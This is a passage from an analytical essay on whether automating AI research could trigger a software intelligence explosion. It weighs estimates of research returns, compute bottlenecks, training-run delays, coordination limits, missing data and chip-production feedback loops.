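This method also counts compute as part of research effort, so an *r* of 1 means that efficiency grows as fast as staff and chips when both grow together. The return to adding researchers alone is lower if they need more chips to be productive.

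### Reasons the true value could be higher

Other errors make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better reinforcement learning or better tools for agents, which have recently been a large part of AI progress. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If better software produces AI systems with better ideas, effective research effort could grow faster than software quality, and progress could accelerate even if *r* is below 1 in the historical data.

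If effort grows in proportion to *A*^1.5, for example, progress accelerates when 1.5 × λ is greater than β, so *r* only has to be above about 0.67. If effort grows in proportion to *A*^0.7, *r* has to be above 1.43, slightly above the average estimate for AI. There is almost no evidence about which exponent is closer to the truth.

The equation may also not hold for AI research. Economists have tested it on growth of a few per cent a year, whereas AI software already improves several-fold a year and the workforce could grow 10,000-fold. The equation also sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough of them it predicts any amount of progress in an afternoon. In practice, some problems have to be solved one after another, and chip speed is limited.

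No one can calculate how far these errors offset each other. The historical estimates make an *r* above 1 quite plausible for AI research in which compute keeps growing. For a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, *r* is probably lower and could well be below 1. The 17-month figure is less credible than the claim that progress would accelerate at all, because it also depends on a value of λ that few economists would accept.

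### Why rapid progress does not settle the matter

AI's current rapid improvement doesn't show that *r* is above 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the strength of the feedback from better AI with the rate at which further progress gets harder. He calls their ratio a reproduction number, like the one that determines whether an epidemic spreads. If research is fully automated and every gain in software feeds back into research without delay, his ratio equals λ/β.

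This ratio does not include the speed of research. A company that doubles its spending may progress faster, but in Burtsev's basic model the feedback is no stronger than before. Progress could therefore be very fast with a ratio of 0.8, or slow at first with a ratio of 1.1. Just above the threshold, acceleration builds so gradually that it would be hard to distinguish from the effect of hiring more people or buying more chips.

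The ratio also falls if some of the gain doesn't reach the next generation of AI. Automated researchers may produce ideas that fail in testing or wait months for human review. With Chan and colleagues' values, *r* is 1.39, but if only 70 per cent of the feedback reached the next generation, the ratio would drop to 0.97 and the acceleration would fade.

To estimate the ratio properly, researchers would need to know how much each improvement in AI would raise the productivity of the next round of research if staff and chips stayed constant. AI companies are in the best position to measure this. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the training compute of recent models. Without those figures, outsiders have to infer the returns to automated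 research from the number of people who write papers.

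## Whether fixed compute would stop the acceleration

Automated researchers would still need compute to test their ideas and to train new models. In a software-only explosion, their number would grow while the supply of chips stayed roughly the same. They might run short of compute for experiments, so that adding more researchers achieved little. They might also find better algorithms that help only in training runs too large for the company's chips. A company could solve one of these problems and still be limited by the other.

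### How companies use their research compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its R&D compute in 2024 for work other than final training runs. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, with the $1 billion being one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which made the total about $5 billion. Final training runs for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the other models released around that time cost about $500 million. The rest went on trial runs, basic research, training data generated by other models, and models that OpenAI never released. The totals are uncertain because they come from investor documents that relied partly on projections.

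*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. Final runs accounted for 12 per cent of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

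Leading companies probably wouldn't spend this much on experiments if their researchers could easily do without them. But the spending doesn't show how much a far larger workforce could achieve with the same experiments.

If the stock of chips is fixed, running more automated researchers also leaves fewer chips for experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

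### Substitutes and complements

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It measures how readily one input replaces the other. For AI research, a simple version is

E = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

*E* is research effort, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour, human or automated. All three equal 1 today, and the halves mean that compute and labour currently matter equally. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

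Suppose that labour grows a thousandfold while compute stays at 1. If σ is 0.71, then ρ is about −0.4 and 1,000^−0.4 is about 0.06, so effort rises to (0.50 + 0.03)^−2.5, or 4.9 times today's level. Even an infinite workforce would raise it to only 5.7 times today's level. If σ is 2.58, then ρ is about 0.61 and 1,000^0.61 is about 69, so effort grows roughly 330-fold and has no upper limit as labour increases.

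| σ | Effort with 2× the labour | Effort with 1,000× the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 1.38× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | 1.40× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 32× | None |
| 2.58 | 1.47× | 330× | None |

Doubling the workforce has almost the same effect in every row, but the effect of a thousandfold increase varies by a factor of more than 150. Small changes in staffing are therefore very weak evidence of what millions of automated researchers could do.

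Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, the returns to research effort, *r*, only have to exceed 1, as they would without a bottleneck.
- If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research effort has to exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling. Progress keeps accelerating only if β is negative, which means that new ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then produce an explosion on their own.

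Even in the middle case, acceleration is hard to sustain with fixed compute. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate from company spending that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort and labour for the other third. This lowers their central estimates of *r* from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6.

A ceiling on effort would still allow a burst of rapid progress. Suppose λ and β are both 1, software quality has been doubling every 4.5 months, and effort suddenly rises 32-fold. Software would then make nearly two years of progress in about six months. By then, growth would have fallen back to its old pace, and it would keep slowing.

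### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how strongly four AI companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. Their data cover DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). If compute's relative price halves, a company that minimises its costs should use four times as much compute per employee if σ is 2, but only 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5.

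Their baseline calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But it treats an hour of chip time as equally useful whatever the size of the company's models. An experiment large enough to guide the training of GPT-2 may be much too small to guide the training of GPT-4.

Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation with near-frontier experiments as the input instead of raw compute. They assumed that the number of these experiments a company can run is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute, so if both grow tenfold, the number stays the same. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company also runs more experiments.

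The estimates disagree because the price of compute fell relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. This suggests that they were using compute in place of labour if the price of compute is the relevant one, but that they had no good substitute for near-frontier experiments if the price of those experiments is.

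The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. It also means that training compute appears on both sides of the equation, so the σ of −0.10 reflects how staff numbers moved with relative prices.

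The true ratio has changed. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

The baseline version has somewhat better data, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed its estimate of σ, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The study is more useful for showing that the dispute depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve.

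### Doing more with the same experiments

Tom Davidson argues in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that limits on compute for experiments would probably not stop an intelligence explosion until its late stages. He presents it as a rough research note.

Sceptics had pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson replies that such studies usually cover only about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, so they are a poor guide to changes of several orders of magnitude. Long-run estimates are also closer to 1, perhaps because firms eventually find production methods that suit the inputs they have. Automated researchers might reorganise their work in this way within days or weeks.

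He adds that these studies measure the effect of having more workers, but not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't establish what σ is for AI research.

Davidson's most important reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is. Progress would then accelerate whenever *r* is above 1, even if labour and compute are strong complements.

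This works only if experiments can stay at a given level of ability. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because they raise the effective compute of the experiments and of the frontier training run equally. A company could avoid this limit by keeping its models at the same level for a while and training them with less and less compute, which would give it more researchers but not more intelligent ones.

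Forethought offers a historical reason to doubt that near-frontier experiments are essential. Over ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer experiments close to frontier size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. A commenter on the essay objected that the number of these experiments might not have fallen within individual companies. A company that now spends $100 million on training a model instead of $1 million could spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of the full run. Davidson thought companies had expanded training faster than their total compute, but he was not confident.

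Researchers could also try to learn more from small experiments, but these can mislead them in both directions. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, cites a researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 and found that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Other ideas look unimpressive until someone tries them in a large model. Better theory might help researchers predict which ideas will scale, but a company that runs few large experiments would have fewer chances to check those predictions.

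Finally, a larger and more capable workforce could choose better experiments, stop failing ones early and make the code more efficient. Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and he doubts that the limit is below thirtyfold. He therefore thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a thousandfold increase in labour raises effort 10-fold to 32-fold. His argument relies on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour.

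Another commenter argued that history had already ruled out compute and labour being strong complements. Compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labour by only three or four. If the formula held with a low σ, labour would have become so scarce relative to compute that extra compute was almost worthless, yet companies still wanted more of both. Davidson agreed that this counted against a low σ for raw compute, but he thought it counted much less against the near-frontier version, because the number of near-frontier experiments had never grown by many orders of magnitude.

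The same commenter imagined a company with OpenAI's resources, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. Such a company would presumably make much slower progress, and it would be surprising if the benefits of faster and better researchers stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff. The thought experiment is persuasive for modest improvements. However, companies buy compute to suit the researchers they have, so it would not be a coincidence if compute became scarce soon after the researchers improved.

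Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware. Ho puts the chance of a similar gain at about 15 per cent. Both figures are personal judgements, but they are fairly close given that Davidson and Ho weigh compute bottlenecks differently.

### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Even if a company could run all the experiments it wanted, the algorithms it discovered might work well only with more training compute than it has. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations were responsible.

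Researchers trained small models with and without particular innovations and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations improved efficiency less than twofold, and the gains partly overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer, but combining the innovations in one model produced a 7.9-fold gain.

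But the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The researchers then extrapolated to the amount of compute that developers typically used for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7× |
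| All other innovations included | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The first two gains both grow with compute. Together they account for about 10 of the 12 doublings in efficiency, or 88 per cent on a logarithmic scale. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas may therefore have come from using a few old ideas in ever larger training runs.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all include one later improvement, which doubles efficiency at every size. Compared with an LSTM, these models become 63 per cent more efficient each year. Compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size, they are always twice as efficient, so the rate of progress is zero. The developer invents nothing new during the series, so the 63 per cent growth comes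 from added compute and would stop if the developer stopped adding it.

In Cunningham and colleagues' toy formula, capability equals training compute (*T*) multiplied by the smaller of *T* and the quality of the algorithms (*A*). If a company's *T* is fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further adds nothing. How long a software-only explosion could last would depend on how far algorithms lag behind the compute already available for training.

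A company with a fixed stock of chips can still raise *T* somewhat. If final training runs use a tenth of its research compute, it could make one run five times larger by raising that share to half. In the formula, this would raise the ceiling on capability from 10,000 to 250,000. But the company can't keep raising the share for long, and its experiments would have little more than half the compute they had before.

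The evidence that real algorithms resemble this formula has gaps. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the results for 2023 required extrapolation over several orders of magnitude of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found only negligible changes in how efficiency varies with scale, although it had to rely on published results. The controlled experiments are better evidence that the effect exists, but they don't show how large it is in frontier models.

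They also leave out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023. Ho thinks better data explains some recent progress more convincingly than scale does. If so, automated researchers might improve models a great deal by writing better training problems, without larger runs.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason fixed compute might not stop the acceleration. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. They would have had no reason to look for an algorithm that needed far more compute than anyone had, and no way to test it. If compute stopped growing, they could look for algorithms that make better use of smaller runs, as academic laboratories already do. Economists call such a shift directed technical change.

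Ho suspects that such algorithms are hard to find, because otherwise someone would probably have found them already. But human researchers have had less reason to look, and automated researchers could search much more widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that if algorithmic gains depend on scale, capability may improve much more with a large fixed compute budget than with a small one. If so, stopping compute growth at today's scale would restrict progress less than stopping it ten years ago would have.

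Models of an intelligence explosion often leave out these limits. In Tadepalli's model, for example, an explosion occurs in 49 per cent of simulations. The only compute it includes is the inference compute that runs automated researchers, and he says it doesn't cover bottlenecks in experiments or training. Adding either bottleneck would lower the figure.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

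Ho and Whitfill argue that existing data can't resolve the question and that researchers should run experiments. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves an algorithm. If groups with little compute did almost as well as those with more, experiment compute would be a weak bottleneck. They also propose testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones, and how much software progress comes from data. They concede that few organisations could afford the tests at frontier scale.

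Cunningham and colleagues propose assigning random amounts of labour as well as compute to research teams. A cheaper version would use AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest would be a survey asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. It would be hard to estimate σ from the survey, because doubling labour has nearly the same effect whether labour and compute are complements or substitutes. Varying AI labour would be much more informative, because a company could change the amount a hundredfold or more.

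Two experiments have since tested parts of the question, though neither varied labour and compute independently. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured whether better choices of experiment can save compute. It gave AI models and 24 human experts research problems such as selecting pretraining data, with up to 40 hours on one H100 chip for each attempt. The participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI system wrote all the code. A model that matched the best expert's result in half the computing time received a score of 2.

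The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Leading models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If better choices had the same effect across a company's research, a year of improvement at that rate would be equivalent to having 16 times as many chips. By comparison, the world's stock of chips has been roughly tripling each year.

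That extrapolation is too generous. The problems gave quick feedback and were easy to score. The experiments also ran one at a time, so the saving was in time on a single chip. A large company runs many experiments in parallel, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that single-chip time and parallel compute are not interchangeable. Final results, regardless of the compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Still, at least on small problems, the experiment supports Davidson's claim that better researchers can partly make up for scarce compute.

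The results were less favourable to automated research in METR's experiment, described by Cunningham and colleagues. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and METR counted the cost of both running the agents and testing their ideas. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly, with each 1 per cent speedup costing roughly $2,500. Since the agents gained little from a larger budget, a lack of good ideas probably limited them before a lack of compute did.

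## Limits of time, coordination, tasks and data

An intelligence explosion could run into other limits even if AI companies had all the compute they wanted. New models take time to train and large groups of researchers are hard to coordinate, but these limits would probably slow an explosion rather than prevent it. Some research tasks may be beyond AI, which could prevent an explosion if those tasks remain a large enough part of research. Many fields also lack the data AI would need to learn them, which would mostly confine an explosion to fields such as programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

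### Time

In the growth equation, every gain in software immediately speeds up research. In practice, AI improves in rounds, and a round that includes a major training run can take three months or more. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

He begins with a gap in the growth equation, in which software quality, *A*, becomes infinite at a fixed date if its growth keeps accelerating at all. Other equations give growth between this and a steady exponential, such as

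dA/dt = A × log(A)

The growth rate is now log(*A*), which rises as the AI improves, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential. But *A* remains finite at every date, because log(*A*) grows only exponentially. The number of zeros in *A* doubles over each fixed period. If that period is a year and *A* starts at 10, it reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10^16 after four.

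This equation would apply if automated researchers learned from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their total number. Ord considers this a narrow case, because crowding or harder problems could easily slow growth below that rate. But once he accounts for the rounds, growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite becomes the normal case.

If every round takes three months, only four fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* can't become infinite by any date, no matter how large the gains are. *A* can become infinite only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Rounds of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, halving each time, would all fit into two years, but rounds of 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, where the length is 12 divided by the number of the round, would not fit into any finite time. If the rounds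 shorten quickly enough, even tiny gains can make *A* infinite, as long as they add up without limit.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while automation shortened generation times, settle into much faster exponential growth once they could get no shorter, and then level off. This is a strong argument against infinite growth, but not against years of progress within months. Ord points out that if automation made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

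A fixed time between model generations would still slow the acceleration considerably. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress reaches ten times its present pace after 17 months. By the fourth doubling, software quality is doubling every two months, which is already shorter than a three-month training run. If the automated workforce improved only every three months, when a new model is ready, and the rest of the calculation stayed the same, progress would take about three years to reach the tenfold pace. Software would have to become millions of times better by then, instead of about 400 times.

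One reply is that developers can improve a model without training a new one from scratch. An AI system could adjust its existing weights with a little extra training, or redesign its scaffold of tools and instructions. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys many methods of this kind. Ord doubts that the quickest ones can go far on their own. An agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold might make some gains, but he expects them to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. Liu and colleagues add that a better agent isn't necessarily better at producing further improvements, and that models sometimes make their work worse when they try to correct it without reliable feedback.

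Better algorithms can also shorten training runs. If a company wants a model only as capable as its last one, doubling training efficiency cuts a three-month run to six weeks. But to get a more capable model from the same chips, it has to use the gain in efficiency for a bigger run instead of a shorter one. Training time would therefore slow an intelligence explosion, and a company could shorten its runs only by giving up some of the gain in ability.

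### Coordination

A company with 20 million automated researchers would also need enough useful work to occupy all of them at once. The growth equation allows for crowding, but it has no point at which extra researchers add nothing. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues that such a point must exist. His example is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

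The ceiling has two causes. Many computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another, learn from the results and put the pieces together. If a company has 20 million automated researchers but can coordinate only 100,000, the rest contribute nothing. Better coordination tools, such as software that manages teams of AI agents, raise the ceiling.

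Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the workforce, the standard growth equation still applies.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce, but faster than steady exponential growth requires, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

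In the growth equation case where λ is 1 and β is 0.72, progress reaches the tenfold pace after 23 months. If the number of researchers who can usefully work together rises in proportion to *A*^0.8 instead of *A*, and this limits research from the beginning, the same acceleration takes more than six years. If the number rises in proportion to *A*^0.72, progress does not accelerate.

Trammell also gives reasons why AI might coordinate better than people. Automated researchers can start with identical knowledge and share code and records without years of training, which could greatly raise the ceiling in one step. They would presumably not leave to found rival companies. They could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding more researchers to coordinate. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might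 have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, although he expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually.

Researchers have barely studied how many agents can usefully work together. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT's training, for a fixed period and seeing when extra agents start to duplicate work. Until someone does this, coordination is a better argument against long acceleration than against an initial burst. Even if the limit were 100,000 useful researchers, that would be 50 times as many as a company with 2,000 has now, and progress would be about seven times as fast if λ is 0.5.

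### Tasks that AI cannot do

Before research is fully automatic, the remaining human work can be a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. Suppose a project needs 100 days of work, and AI learns to do 95 of them instantly. People still need five days for the rest, so the project finishes 20 times sooner. If AI does its part ten times as fast as people instead of instantly, the project takes 14.5 days and the speed-up is only about seven times. However good AI becomes at its own share,

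maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the work left to people

This assumes that more AI work can't make up for too little human work. Sometimes it can. A thousand extra experiments might partly compensate for poor choices about which experiments to run. Tadepalli allows for this with an elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ. When σ is zero, every task is indispensable and the simple formula holds. His baseline is 0.61, which gives much higher ceilings:

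| Share of tasks left to people | Most that research effort can grow if σ is 0 | If σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 6× |
| 10% | 10× | 370× |
| 5% | 20× | 2,200× |
| 1% | 100× | 130,000× |

In both columns, AI labour is unlimited and all the human researchers move to the tasks that AI can't do. The ceilings apply to research effort, and crowding would make progress speed up by less than effort does. If σ is zero, a 5 per cent human share would prevent progress from accelerating without limit, but a twentyfold increase in effort could still produce years of progress within months. If people had to do a quarter of the work, effort could rise only fourfold.

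The share of research tasks done by humans may also keep shrinking. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress in AI. Gains in capability increase the share of research tasks that AI can do, while gains in efficiency increase the work that each chip does on those tasks. A company needs both, because the human tasks become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, and the same AI workforce has to cover more and more tasks if only capability does.

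To measure capability, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. He calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work, based on how long people took to do 96 of METR's tasks. If people did half of all research tasks today, four doublings would reduce their share to 1.3 per cent.

He then calculates how many times each kind of progress doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both numbers must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and people. His baseline estimate is 3.45 for capability, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Capability improves too slowly in 14 per cent of his simulations and efficiency in 44 per cent, with some overlap. By this measure, the computing power needed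 to run AI is a more likely obstacle than the difficulty of the tasks.

But the measure probably understates how hard the last tasks are, because METR's tasks barely test whether AI can choose a promising research direction. If that ability doesn't improve with the time horizon, part of the human share won't shrink the way Tadepalli predicts.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people will hand over to AI anything they can specify as a task and keep the "interstitial tasks", which are essential but hard to define. As a precedent, he points out that many companies already have AI write nearly all their code but deliver software only moderately faster. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, similarly expects AI to surpass people within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. He thinks this will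 make experiments much easier without making the resulting models very different.

AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the training process. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one by a factor of 100 and can't improve the other, the total falls by only about half. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Rapid gains in such parts could look like the start of an intelligence explosion but end within months.

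### Data and breadth

AI research could accelerate without AI becoming much better at other work. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the feedback loop needs only the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms. Broad capabilities accelerate too if better algorithms keep improving them as much as before. Suppose the feedback in AI research has a total strength of 1.2, above the threshold of 1. If each 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent, the total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9, so algorithms accelerate but broad capabilities do not.

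A narrow acceleration might be hard to tell from a general one. Ord notes that a time horizon could become infinite if AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task tested, even if it still lacked creativity or learned slowly from new experience.

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) gives the most detailed argument that an explosion would be narrow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Reed argues that AI, like people, becomes good at what it practises, and that AI companies can't give it practice at most jobs. The internet contains an enormous amount of code, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Learning a job from such text, he says, is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

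He considers three ways around the problem:

- AI could learn more from each example. Reed replies that this doesn't help when there are no examples, as with records that show which drone design would contribute most to a war.
- AI could practise in simulations. But automated researchers would need to know how the real task works to judge whether a simulation was accurate. In business or politics, success also depends on preferences that customers and voters reveal only when they act.
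- AI could learn on the job as people do. Reed doubts that researchers could develop a good method for this without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

He concludes that automated researchers working in isolation would raise their test scores without becoming much more capable outside the laboratory. AI would have to gain broad ability by being used across the economy, which is slow and expensive. He admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

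The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) defends the opposite view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He argues that methods developed for narrow purposes often work much more widely. Researchers designed the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. Automated researchers could also aim at general measures that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters a new video game.

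Patel adds that improving data doesn't necessarily require experts in other fields. A study he supported compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers had found better ways to filter and generate text, which automated researchers could presumably do too. Patel expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He concedes that GPT-6 can't replace his video editor, even though it can solve a Millennium Prize problem.

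Patel's evidence shows that AI companies can improve general ability a great deal with the text they have, but not that they can teach skills for which nobody has recorded the work. His video-game test partly answers Reed's doubts about learning on the job, because researchers can build many unfamiliar games inside a data centre. A system that learned a new trade as quickly as a person would still need time in that trade, although its copies could then share what it had learned. Missing data therefore seems more likely to delay progress outside AI research than to block it permanently.

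The same problem may exist within AI research, however. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They point out that most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use checkable tasks. When their team had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If research depends on open-ended judgement, this weakness would limit the feedback loop itself as well as the range of fields that benefit.

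Patel replies that AI research has many checkable measures of success. His critic Cindy Wu objects that choosing measures that AI can't exploit is most of the work. The rejected papers are early evidence for her view, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve. The group also expects human and organisational change to determine how quickly advanced AI transforms society. A new drug would still need clinical trials, for example, so rapid gains in AI's ability could take years to affect patients.

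### Whether the limits add up

Several limits that would each only slow progress could together prevent an explosion, because each may weaken the same feedback loop. With Chan and colleagues' values, losing 30 per cent of the feedback is enough to make the acceleration fade. If slow training, poor coordination and missing human judgement each cut the feedback by a fifth, the combined loss would be about 49 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

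In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer and technology forecaster Ramez Naam estimates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He cites the difficulty of real research, diminishing returns and the growing resources needed to maintain the current pace, but still expects AI to improve extremely quickly compared with other technologies. In a later essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains.

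Naam bases his chart of the loop's strength on Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own rough calculation puts the loop much closer to the threshold. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, so the loop would have to become only about 1.7 times as strong. Both estimates imply that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026. The difference between them matters for how soon it could start, especially as Cunningham and colleagues find that the gain from each point has recently been increasing. Naam accepts that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he also wants better data.

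## Feedback through chips and the wider economy

A software-only explosion has to run on the chips a company already has. If AI also helps design, make or pay for new chips, the extra feedback could be enough to accelerate a software loop that is too weak to sustain itself. But this feedback takes longer to arrive.

### Three loops and their delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three loops. In the first, AI improves AI software, which a company can use almost at once. In the second, AI designs better chips, but the company has to wait for manufacturers to produce and install them. In the third, AI increases the number of chips by helping to build chip factories, the machines inside them and the power stations that supply data centres. This loop is the slowest, at least until robots can do much of the construction.

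Each loop speeds up a different part of the growth in effective compute. The table starts from the yearly growth factors that Genewein and colleagues use, which multiply to about 11. Its last column shows what would happen if AI fitted two years of growth in one factor into a single year.

| Loop | What it improves | Growth per year | Effective compute growth if this factor's pace doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
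| Software | Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 34× |
| Chip design | Performance per dollar | 1.5× | 17× |
| Chip production | Number of chips, roughly measured by investment | 2.5× | 28× |

Doubling the pace of chip design would help least, because chips improve slowly to begin with. But chip research responds unusually well to extra effort. Thorstad cites an eighteen-fold rise in research effort over 43 years, which is only about four doublings. Chips that doubled in performance every two years would have doubled more than 20 times over the same period, so the rise in effort is weaker evidence of steeply diminishing returns than it seems. If AI could multiply chip designers' effort many times over, hardware might therefore improve much more than twice as fast.

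### Davidson's compute-centric framework

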